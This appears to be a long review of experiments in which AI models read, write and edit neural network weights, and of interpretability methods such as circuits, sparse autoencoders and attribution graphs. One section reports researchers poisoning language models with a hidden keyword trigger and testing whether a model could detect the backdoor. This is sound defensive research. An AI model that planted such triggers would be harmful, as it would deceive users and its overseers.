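| Name the language of a small text model and find its copying heads | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 |
| Pick the more flattering of two language models | 270 million | Python | Failed until it could see attention patterns, then 3 of 3 |
| Make a language model better at mathematics | 800 million | Python and 50 runs | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

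Astra worked from printed weights alone, or almost alone, only on networks with up to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, it wrote Python programs to do the analysis. Honnibal argues that presenting these experiments together suggests one deep ability, even though they used quite different techniques. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) also thinks the two topics deserve separate treatment.

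The results also vary in strength. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praises the MIT team for publishing every prompt, reply and piece of code, which made the claims unusually easy to check. The scores of the repaired and written networks come from hundreds or thousands of trials each, but the reading results come from three or four correct answers, and guessing between two models would get three out of three right one time in eight. Maier finds the search for copying heads more convincing, because the heads Astra identified exactly matched the researchers' measurements in all three text models. Astra found them by multiplying weight matrices, a method Elhage and colleagues published in 2021.

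### The edit to Qwen

The last experiment in the table attracted the most attention. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that can write out its reasoning before it answers. It often gets stuck and repeats the same few lines. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers ran into the limit of 32,768 tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed from the published logs how Astra fixed this:

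1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair contained useful reasoning and the other a repetitive version of it.
2. It ran all eight texts through the model and averaged the residual stream separately over the useful and the repetitive ones. The difference between the two averages is the loop direction, u, in which the running sum shifts when the model repeats itself.
3. In each of two MLP layers, it selected the 64 neurons that pushed the sum furthest in this direction on repetitive text.
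4. It changed each selected neuron's output weights from w to w − 6(u·w)u, where u·w is how far the neuron pushes in the loop direction.

A neuron that used to add 2 units in the loop direction now adds 2 − 12 = −10 units, so it pushes the model away from repetition. Its effect in every perpendicular direction is unchanged. Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, so the edit covered 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33%, and the score on MATH-500 rose about sixfold.

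Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit removed an obstacle and did not make the model better at mathematics. When they repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely gets stuck, Astra raised its score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Turning off Qwen's written reasoning, which is the default setting, might have worked just as well. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited model scored between 44% and 52% with reasoning off.

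*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that a competent researcher would have taken the same steps, because finding a direction and editing the weights that write to it is an established technique. Barry reproduced most of the gain without a language model, using a simple program that detects repetition to get the loop direction and a standard optimisation method to choose the weights. This raised the MATH-500 score to 47.8%, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests, and changed an eighth as many weights.

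Astra found one direction that matters for one fault. The more important point for decompilation is that this did not require knowing how Qwen solves a problem or what the other 99.98% of the weights do.

### Decompiling a Breakout network

The experiment that came closest to the goal of a readable program was part of a three-day effort by Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, to repeat and extend the MIT work. They began with networks that Astra wrote for a miniature version of Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The board is a 10-by-10 grid, with six inputs per cell for different kinds of object. These 600 inputs feed two layers of 32 neurons each, followed by six outputs, one for each possible action. Each network has 20,486 weights and biases.

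Astra wrote all of these numbers in a single reply, without running any code. Its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, while the one in the MIT post had scored 517. To check that Astra was not reproducing a network from its training data, Goworek and colleagues also asked it for networks for mirrored and upside-down boards. Those networks averaged 515, while a network for the standard board scored almost nothing on either board.

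Astra seems to plan a strategy first and then translate it into weights, much as Tracr translates a program into weights. In the MIT network, only 815 of the 20,486 parameters are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 neurons in the first layer do anything. Many of the weights are in the hundreds, so a small change in the input turns a neuron fully on or off.

Goworek and colleagues tested this by asking for the strategy back. They gave the weights of one of Astra's Breakout networks to Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, and separately to Astra, and asked each to write an equivalent Python program. Both also received the rules and source code of the game. They could use Python to analyse the weights, but had instructions not to run the network or simulate the game. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four. Their programs had the same plan, which in outline is:

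```
column = landing_column(ball, direction)   # allows for bounces off the walls
if paddle < column: return "right"
if paddle > column: return "left"
return "stay"
```

Two neurons track the ball's direction, four compute where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. No part of the network responds to the bricks. In all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested, both programs chose the same action as the network.

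Two further results make it very unlikely that the two models wrote a sensible Breakout program from general knowledge and matched a sensible network by luck. When told nothing about the game, both models wrote programs that reproduced the network's outputs in every board position, and they worked out that the inputs formed a 10-by-10 grid. They also decompiled three networks that other language models had written. Two of these played Breakout badly, scoring 14 and 1, and the programs matched them in every state tested, including their mistakes.

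The full goal is therefore achievable for this network. A short program replaces its 20,486 numbers, a person can follow every line, and testing found no errors in any of the states tried. But we can infer little from this result about trained networks, because this one, like compiled software, started as a readable program.

The networks that Astra and Opus 5.5 wrote use 4% and 6% of their weights, and half of the weights they use are larger than 10 and 30, respectively. A network trained with PPO on such a game uses nearly all of its weights, and half of them are smaller than 0.08. A reader can follow a few strong connections from the ball to the paddle in the written network, while thousands of weak connections may all contribute to the trained network's choice of action. Goworek and colleagues decompiled only networks that language models had written.

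### Programs against written networks

Goworek and colleagues also asked several models to write the same game strategies as ordinary Python. The table gives average scores over 1,000 games. In Asterix, another of the miniature games, the player collects treasure and avoids enemies.

| Model | Breakout, program | Breakout, network | Asterix, program | Asterix, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | 3 | 32 | 1 |
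| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 580 | 31 | 25 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 79 | 31 | 301 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 626 | 112 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 696 | 457 | 127 | 66 |
| PPO, 500 million steps | – | 25 | – | 55 |

Every model scored higher with a program than with a network. In July, Opus 5 could already write an excellent Breakout program, but almost all of the program's quality was lost when the model translated it into a network. Astra's networks keep between half and two thirds of its programs' scores, and Goworek and colleagues identify this translation as the new ability. Opus 5.5's Breakout average is low mainly because it ran out of output before writing any weights in two of its three attempts, which count as zero. The third attempt scored 336.

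The PPO scores come from the MIT post and are probably too low to be a fair standard. Another team reported about 679 on Breakout with a well-tuned version of PPO, though it may have scored the game differently. So training can probably produce a network about as good as the best program here.

These games suit the method because a few rules are enough to play them well. Recognising handwriting is different, since people can recognise a 9 without being able to state a rule that covers every way of writing one. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network to classify images of handwritten digits, again in one reply and without access to the images:

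| Method | Digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Astra's written networks, average of three | 50% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82% |
| Training the same network on 60,000 images | 97% |

Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and patches of ink, and matched them against several hand-made variants of each digit. This worked fairly well for 0 and 1 but recognised only about a fifth of the 9s. Guessing would get 10%, so Astra's verbal idea of what digits look like was useful. But Astra's plan left out a great deal that the trained network learned from the images. A readable program for that network would have to put at least some of this into words, and Astra's attempt suggests that a strong language model can't already do this.

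### Reading networks that came from training

The networks whose games Astra named in the MIT post were trained in the ordinary way, so they are a better test of reading weights. Goworek and colleagues confirmed the result. Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. Much smaller models have some of this ability. Willison got Qwen 3.8 27B to identify the games on a laptop, though in the Turing team's larger test it was right in only 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights.

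The task is easier than it sounds because Astra had information on which inputs stood for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Each first-layer weight corresponds to one cell of the board and one of these categories. If the player never enters a cell, training never adjusts the weights for "player in this cell", and they keep their small starting values. A map of the larger weights therefore shows where the player goes. Goedecke drew these maps with three lines of Python. In the Breakout map, the player occupies a row along the bottom, and the Pac-Man map shows the corridors of a maze.

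To find out whether Astra could read anything beyond the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games:

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, where the player hits moles by choosing "do nothing" | The nine holes, in a three-by-three grid, some with something dangerous in them | That "do nothing" hits a mole |
| A falling asteroid that must hit a spaceship | A moving target on the bottom row, reached by going down past moving hazards | That the spaceship fires the hazards |
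| A shooter fixed to the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire | The single row; in one attempt of three, the firing as well | That a missed shot comes back round the other side |

Astra was reading the layout. Given an earlier Whac-A-Mole network that had learned to use only six of the holes, it found exactly those six. In one attempt at the shooter, it also noticed strong weights for "up" and "down" although the player never left its row, and inferred that these actions must do something other than move. Otherwise it mostly recovered where things are and missed what the actions do. A decompiled program would have to contain the rules the network uses to turn positions into actions, and these depend on the later layers.

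In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, but no labelled inputs or tools. Some of the model's arithmetic was impressive. For example, it inferred that one network's training had stopped after about three steps, because a stored statistic that starts at 1 and can lose a tenth of its value per step was close to 0.9³, or 0.729.

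Opus 5.5 was much less reliable at identifying what the networks recognise. It correctly named CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, as the training data for one classifier. Ahmed then renumbered that classifier's outputs, which doesn't change what it has learned. Opus 5.5 still found the group of four outputs that belonged together, but it named the outputs in the usual CIFAR-10 order, so it described those for cars, ships and trucks as four-legged animals. It also mistook a nearly perfect classifier of satellite images for another animal classifier. It correctly noticed that a feature for dark green favoured one output, but called that output "frog" when it stood for trees.

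In the sessions Ahmed quotes, Opus 5.5 reported that it had not traced most of the middle layers. Nobody could easily follow 125,000 weights by hand in one reply, so these results may reflect the lack of a calculator as much as a lack of understanding. But *Same Fix, Different Weights*, a replication of the MIT experiments with Claude, found the same pattern. It concludes that the model reads structures it can recognise or construct and otherwise relies on its expectations about what data a network was trained on.

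*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) lists attention circuits, the inputs a game-playing network depends on, and familiar kinds of controller as readable structures.

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could find a hidden fault in a language model without running it, which is the use that matters most for safety. They trained pairs of models with 190 million parameters and poisoned one model in each pair so that it would write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword. Astra could read the weights as text but could not run any code. When the poison had been present throughout training, Astra picked the poisoned model in all 10 attempts. When the researchers added the poison in a short extra round of training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 attempts, a score that guessing would match or beat about one time in six.

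Even the perfect score came from a side effect. Astra noticed that training had changed the embeddings of some very rare tokens in one model but not in the other, and concluded that these tokens were the trigger. The changes probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. In a harder test, Astra had to choose between two sets of small modifications to a language model, one harmless and one that made the model lie or run a scam. It was right in 23 of 32 cases, and guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. It never found a trigger or described what a malicious model would do.

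### Constructed and trained weights compared

The most systematic comparison of the two kinds of network is *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, by Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) of Stanford University. They set Astra 210 tasks on small networks, such as repairing, merging, compressing or checking them, and scored 1,461 attempts. Astra could write Python and run a network up to 50 times, but could not train anything. It passed 83% of the attempts, and its success depended heavily on what determined the right answer:

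| What determines the right answer | Passed |
|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 |
| The weights and some stated statistical assumptions | 256 of 271 |
| The network's behaviour on real data that Astra could not see | 514 of 742 |

Astra never failed on a network that the researchers had constructed with a program, even though they had shuffled and rescaled the neurons in some of these networks to hide the design. In one task, Astra had to work out how many steps each output of a network with six counters would take to start repeating. The answer could exceed 10 trillion steps, but a single run covered only 1,024. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and used the periods to calculate the answer. For example, two counters with periods of 7 and 11 would return to their starting point together after 77 steps.

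Of the 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights. The other two were attempts to write a photo classifier from only the names of its classes. On tasks with trained weights, Astra failed 31% of attempts when the answer depended on unseen data, but only 6% when it did not. Every task that supplied weights and depended on unseen data used trained weights, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of trained weights from the effect of unseen data.

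One failure shows how a plausible reading of the weights can go wrong. Astra had to edit a classifier of dog and cat breeds to merge pairs of similar breeds into single classes. In all ten attempts, it gave each merged class roughly the average of the two breeds' weights. Suppose one breed's weights for two features are (4, 0) and the other's are (0, 4). A photograph of the first breed with features (1, 0) originally scored 4. With the averaged weights (2, 2) it scores only 2, so it loses to a third class that scores 3. Taking the larger of each pair of weights gives (4, 4) and keeps the score at 4. This rule passed on eight of the ten networks. Astra worked it out itself once the researchers added the hint that the features are never negative.

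Newer models are improving quickly. On 30 attempts drawn from tasks where Astra had done worst, its successor Astra 6.2 passed 29, including 14 of the 15 that depended on unseen photographs. Astra had passed one of those 15. Some of that gain comes from choosing Astra's worst results for the comparison. The trained networks also had at most about 400,000 parameters, and none was a language model. *WeightBench* (2026), a separate set of tests that includes language models, found that AI models could write small controllers from scratch but lacked the precision to repair or compress a large language model without seriously damaging its other abilities.

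## How much of a large language model has been explained

Nobody has written a complete description of an ordinary language model, but several teams have explained parts of one. Their results are hard to add up because one team counts attention heads, another counts prompts and a third counts neurons.

### One behaviour in GPT-2

The best-known early attempt concerned GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on such sentences at about 80%. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. In outline, the circuit has three steps:

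1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") use this to turn later heads' attention away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise its score.

As a program, this is:

```
names = ["John", "Mary", "John"]
return [n for n in names if names.count(n) == 1][0]    # "Mary"
```

The circuit contains 18% of the model's heads, but it doesn't explain 18% of the model, because the same heads may do other things in other sentences and the explanation leaves out the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit could do the task alone, whether anything outside it could also do the task, and whether it contained heads it didn't need. The results supported their explanation but pointed to gaps in it.

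The circuit is now too well known to be a good test of AI systems that do interpretability research, because a system that appears to find it may only be recalling it from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces replies in which Claude describes the circuit and credits its discoverers.

### Sparse autoencoders

A whole attention head is a coarse unit, and many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated inputs. Researchers who blamed superposition trained sparse autoencoders to recover the overlapping features. A common version works like this:

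1. An encoder compares the activations at one place in the model with every direction in a large dictionary, and gives each feature a score.
2. It keeps the few highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results.

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary until this total is as close as possible to the original activations.

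Suppose a layer has only two activations and stores five features in directions 72 degrees apart, as in the toy network described earlier. The activations 0.62 and 1.90 are hard to interpret separately, but together they form a vector of length 2 in the direction of the second feature. That feature scores 2, its two neighbours score 0.62 and the others score less than zero. An autoencoder that keeps only the highest score outputs "feature 2, strength 2" and rebuilds the activations perfectly. If the fourth feature had also been weakly active, the autoencoder would have dropped it, and the rebuilt activations would have been slightly wrong.

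Researchers test how much such errors matter by putting the rebuilt activations into the model and letting it continue. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits requires inserting autoencoders at several layers, which may make the predictions even worse.

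Many papers made the damage look small by comparing it with the damage from setting all the layer's activations to zero. If a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the autoencoder and 12 with the activations zeroed, the autoencoder "recovers" 98% of the loss. But an increase from 2.0 to 2.2 can undo most of a model's training. Leo Gao agreed in a reply to Bushnaq that the zero baseline gives misleadingly high scores.

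### Attribution graphs

A list of active features, like a snapshot of a program's variables, doesn't show how the model computed them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, addressed this with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features, but it learns to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs from their inputs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

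A perfect transcoder could replace all the MLP layers. When the team's largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, replaced those layers in an 18-layer test model, the model's top choice for the next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted incorrectly or that were very easy for it to predict, so the figure for ordinary text could be different. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024, a transcoder with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of about 22%, with an average of 235 features active at each token.

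Since the transcoder is not accurate enough to run alone, the researchers correct it separately for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record where every attention head looks. They hold these attention patterns fixed from then on.
2. At each layer and token, they subtract the transcoder's output from the real MLP output and add the difference back as an error term. The corrected version then gives exactly the original model's answer.
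3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one by multiplying its activation by the weight between them.
4. They delete the features and connections that have little influence on the answer. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and error terms and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. They group related features by hand and label the groups.

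The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of how features led from one prompt to one answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Haiku. Their first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. Both groups activate features for saying "Austin". A direct connection also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through Texas, and a late feature slightly lowers the score of "Austin". As code, the graph looks roughly like this:

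```
state = "Texas"                     # from "Dallas"
score["Austin"] += w1               # from state and "capital"
score["Austin"] += w2               # shortcut from "Dallas"
score["Austin"] -= w3               # purpose unknown; perhaps limits confidence
score["Austin"] += errors           # whatever the transcoder missed
```

The graph describes the corrected version, so the researchers checked it by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate step about the state and that the label is roughly right.

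The "Texas" label is still approximate. One of the features with that label responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this question but could matter a lot in another prompt.

Another graph concerned a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku ended the line with "habit". They found features for planned rhymes in about half the poems they examined.

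### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Someone with practice can usually get the overall picture from a graph in an hour or two, but each graph covers only one answer to one prompt.

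An error term affects later features but has no inputs of its own, so a reader tracing an answer backwards has to stop there. Suppose the features for "Austin" receive 5 units of input from "Texas", 2 from "capital" and 3 from error terms. The reader knows that 30% of the input is unexplained, but not which words in the prompt it came from. These gaps accumulate along a path. In one graph for the 18-layer model, features supplied about 80% of the input to the important parts, but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt.

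Sometimes the error terms hide nearly all of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing code in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal. A transcoder is likely to do badly on text unlike its training data, and safety researchers may most need an explanation for such text.

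Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why heads attend where they do. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the word came from the earlier "Sally", but not that a head attended to it because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows information coming from option B, but not how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year.

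### Programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried to describe where heads look with ordinary Python. They recorded the attention patterns of every head in four models while the models read simple children's stories. For each head, they then went through these steps:

1. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 example sentences and a summary of the head's strongest attention weights.
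2. Claude wrote a Python function that takes only the sentence and predicts how much each token attends to every other token.
3. They compared the predictions with the real patterns, showed Claude the best and worst examples, and asked for one revision.
4. They kept whichever version did better on new sentences.

Each program's score was the overlap between the attention it predicted and the real attention. For example, a token might give three other tokens 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of its attention, while the program predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The smaller of the real and predicted values for each token add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the overlap is 0.7 ÷ 1.3, or 54%.

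This produced 1,664 programs, one per head, for about $150. The researchers then tried every program on every head in the same model. For 96% of GPT-2's heads and nearly all of TinyLlama's, the best program was one Claude had written for a different head. Many heads scored below 60%, but the average overlap for the best programs was 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B. The paper gives GPT-2's average as 69% in one place and 61% in another.

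A program can also replace a head's real attention pattern while the model runs. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads in order of overlap, starting with the best. With a quarter of the heads replaced (36 of 144 in GPT-2, 176 of 704 in TinyLlama and 168 of 672 in Llama-3B), perplexity rose by an average of 16% at best. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.15. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, an increase of 0.13 was equivalent to losing almost three quarters of the training. The conversion differs between models, but a 16% rise in perplexity may be a larger drop in performance than it sounds.

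The researchers also replaced 30% to 40% of the heads without significantly lowering scores on multiple-choice tests, and they conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. This result is less impressive because deleting heads did about as little harm to the scores until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Many of the best-matched heads mainly attend to the first token, a simple behavior that a one-line program describes well but that seems to occur when a head has little to contribute.

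The programs also compute only which tokens a head attends to. The original weights still determine what the head copies from those tokens and what effect this has. In GPT-2, the weights that determine which tokens heads attend to make up about a sixth of all the weights in the layers, so programs for a quarter of the heads replace about 4% of the layers' weights.

### Circuits made of neurons

The methods so far assume that neurons are too tangled to read directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because many of them used the numbers that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. Each of these numbers mixes thousands of neurons, and nothing in the architecture encourages it to have a meaning of its own. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits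 they found were about 100 times smaller.

Researchers studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, chooses between "have" and "has" after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", where "have" is correct. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice, kept the highest-scoring ones and replaced the others with their average activations. With a better way of estimating the contributions, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons.

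The circuit contains about 0.04% of the model's 458,752 neurons, but it only chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb in four kinds of sentence. The team also looked for the Dallas circuit in a version of Llama and found small groups of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state. Finding the same steps in another company's model, without a transcoder, makes it less likely that the transcoder created them.

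### Goodfire's case for readable neurons

Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a much broader claim in late 2026. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Nobody yet understands the remaining 2% to 4%. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two sums together, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The two signs can have different meanings, so Cammarata counts each as a pole.

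These figures are far higher than earlier ones. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable. Cammarata attributes the increase to better tools and newer models, but calls the new estimate preliminary. It depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to text about the Titanic and weakly to text about other voyages and steam engines, which could count as one job or several.

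Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. At every token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. The neurons kept differ from token to token, so the result does not mean that the other 92% are useless.

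AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The second model guessed a neuron's activation at each token. With these guesses in place of the strong activations, the main model regained 73% of the performance that it had lost without the neuron and could have regained.
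- A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 73% is the most relevant result for a readable program, because it measures whether a description can perform part of a neuron's function. The 95% is easier to achieve, because a judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can tell a passage about Denver from a random one without knowing when the neuron fires on passages about Utah.

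Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output. One neuron in a Llama model raises the score of "John" in two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact.

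Neurons also have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

### The dispute over superposition

Cammarata concludes more broadly that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to have several functions. This challenge deserves some weight because Cammarata helped find the original example, in which InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. The researchers who found it had assumed that later layers recover the car feature from this combination of neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing does, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

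The alternative explanation is that neurons grow by acquiring related meanings. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Cammarata also blames the design of InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained it on the same data and at the same size, with later improvements to the architecture, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

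That is good evidence that much of the mess in InceptionV1 was avoidable, but it doesn't show that features never overlap. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that neurons can have several jobs even without superposition, so the number of jobs per neuron can't by itself show whether features overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 458,752 neurons all write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Each neuron adds its own fixed pattern, and at most 4,096 patterns can be perpendicular to one another. Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, their effects would overlap in the sum that later layers read.

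There is also older evidence against interpreting neurons one at a time. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on the directions in which activations varied most. Cammarata could reply that individual neurons are easier to interpret in newer architectures.

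The most direct reply to Goodfire concerns size. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one had to keep at every token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models in the four families of ordinary, non-expert models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
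|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

At five seconds per description, a person working eight hours a day would need about 50 days to read descriptions of what the largest Gemma model's neurons were doing at one token. A reader could answer most questions without reading them all, but a complete description would have to include them.

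inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out an expert that is active at every token, which the researchers had not touched. Once that expert is included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. And in two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. A neuron that receives only tokens from computer code will look like a code neuron whatever it does. That check has not yet been run on Goodfire's model.

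testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the descriptions work on. The post proposes testing them on gibberish, on attempts to get round a model's safety training and on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A description may work well on ordinary text and fail on these, and so miss the behaviour that safety researchers are looking for.

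### Explanations of untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many interpretability methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. The paper compares this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

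In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of texts were ones that activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models.

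A random network can have describable features because it still responds similarly each time to the same word. A direction in its activations that responds to "Tuesday" can be correctly labeled "fires on 'Tuesday'", even though the network has learned nothing. Even with a trained model, the scores fell to nearly chance when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared.

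One difference was that features in the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract, while features in the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. So the autoencoders may well have found real features in the trained models, but a high average score for the descriptions is not evidence that they did.

Some results in this section are more exposed to the problem than others. Goodfire's 95% score for predicting when a neuron fires needs a comparison with an untrained network. The 73% is harder to get by accident, since an untrained network has no performance to lose or regain. The Dallas test is stronger still, because changing Texas to California produced a specific, correct new answer.

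### Self-repair

Ablation has the opposite weakness, because an important part can look unimportant when other parts compensate for its removal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this self-repair the hydra effect. For example, GPT-2's circuit for names includes backup name movers, which do little until someone removes the main ones.

Suppose a main head gives "Mary" 5 points, and a backup head gives 4 points only when the main one is missing:

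| Heads removed | Points for "Mary" |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Main | 4 |
| Backup | 5 |
| Both | 0 |

A researcher who tested each head separately would conclude that one contributes 1 point and the other nothing, although together they account for all 5. To find the backup, researchers have to remove both heads at once, and in a large model they do not know which combinations to try.

Researchers can detect some backups by removing an entire circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives. When Arora and colleagues removed the roughly 200 neurons in their verb circuit, the model's preference for the right form almost disappeared, so no neurons elsewhere had taken over. Goodfire's test of descriptions is harder to interpret because other neurons may compensate for a removed one. If they do, the measured damage understates what the removed neuron normally does, and the 73% refers only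 to the damage that remains.

A complete description would probably have to include the backup heads, because an unusual input could silence the main head, just as a researcher can by damaging the model. A program without the backup would then give the wrong answer.

### From labels to a program that runs

Even perfect labels for every neuron would provide only the program's variables. The program also needs functions that compute each variable from earlier ones, and it has to run without the original network. None of the methods above gets that far:

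| Explanation | What the explanation replaced | What still came from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention programs | Where a quarter of the heads look | What those heads copy, the other heads and all the MLP layers |
| Attribution graph | The MLP layers, for one prompt | The attention patterns and the error terms |
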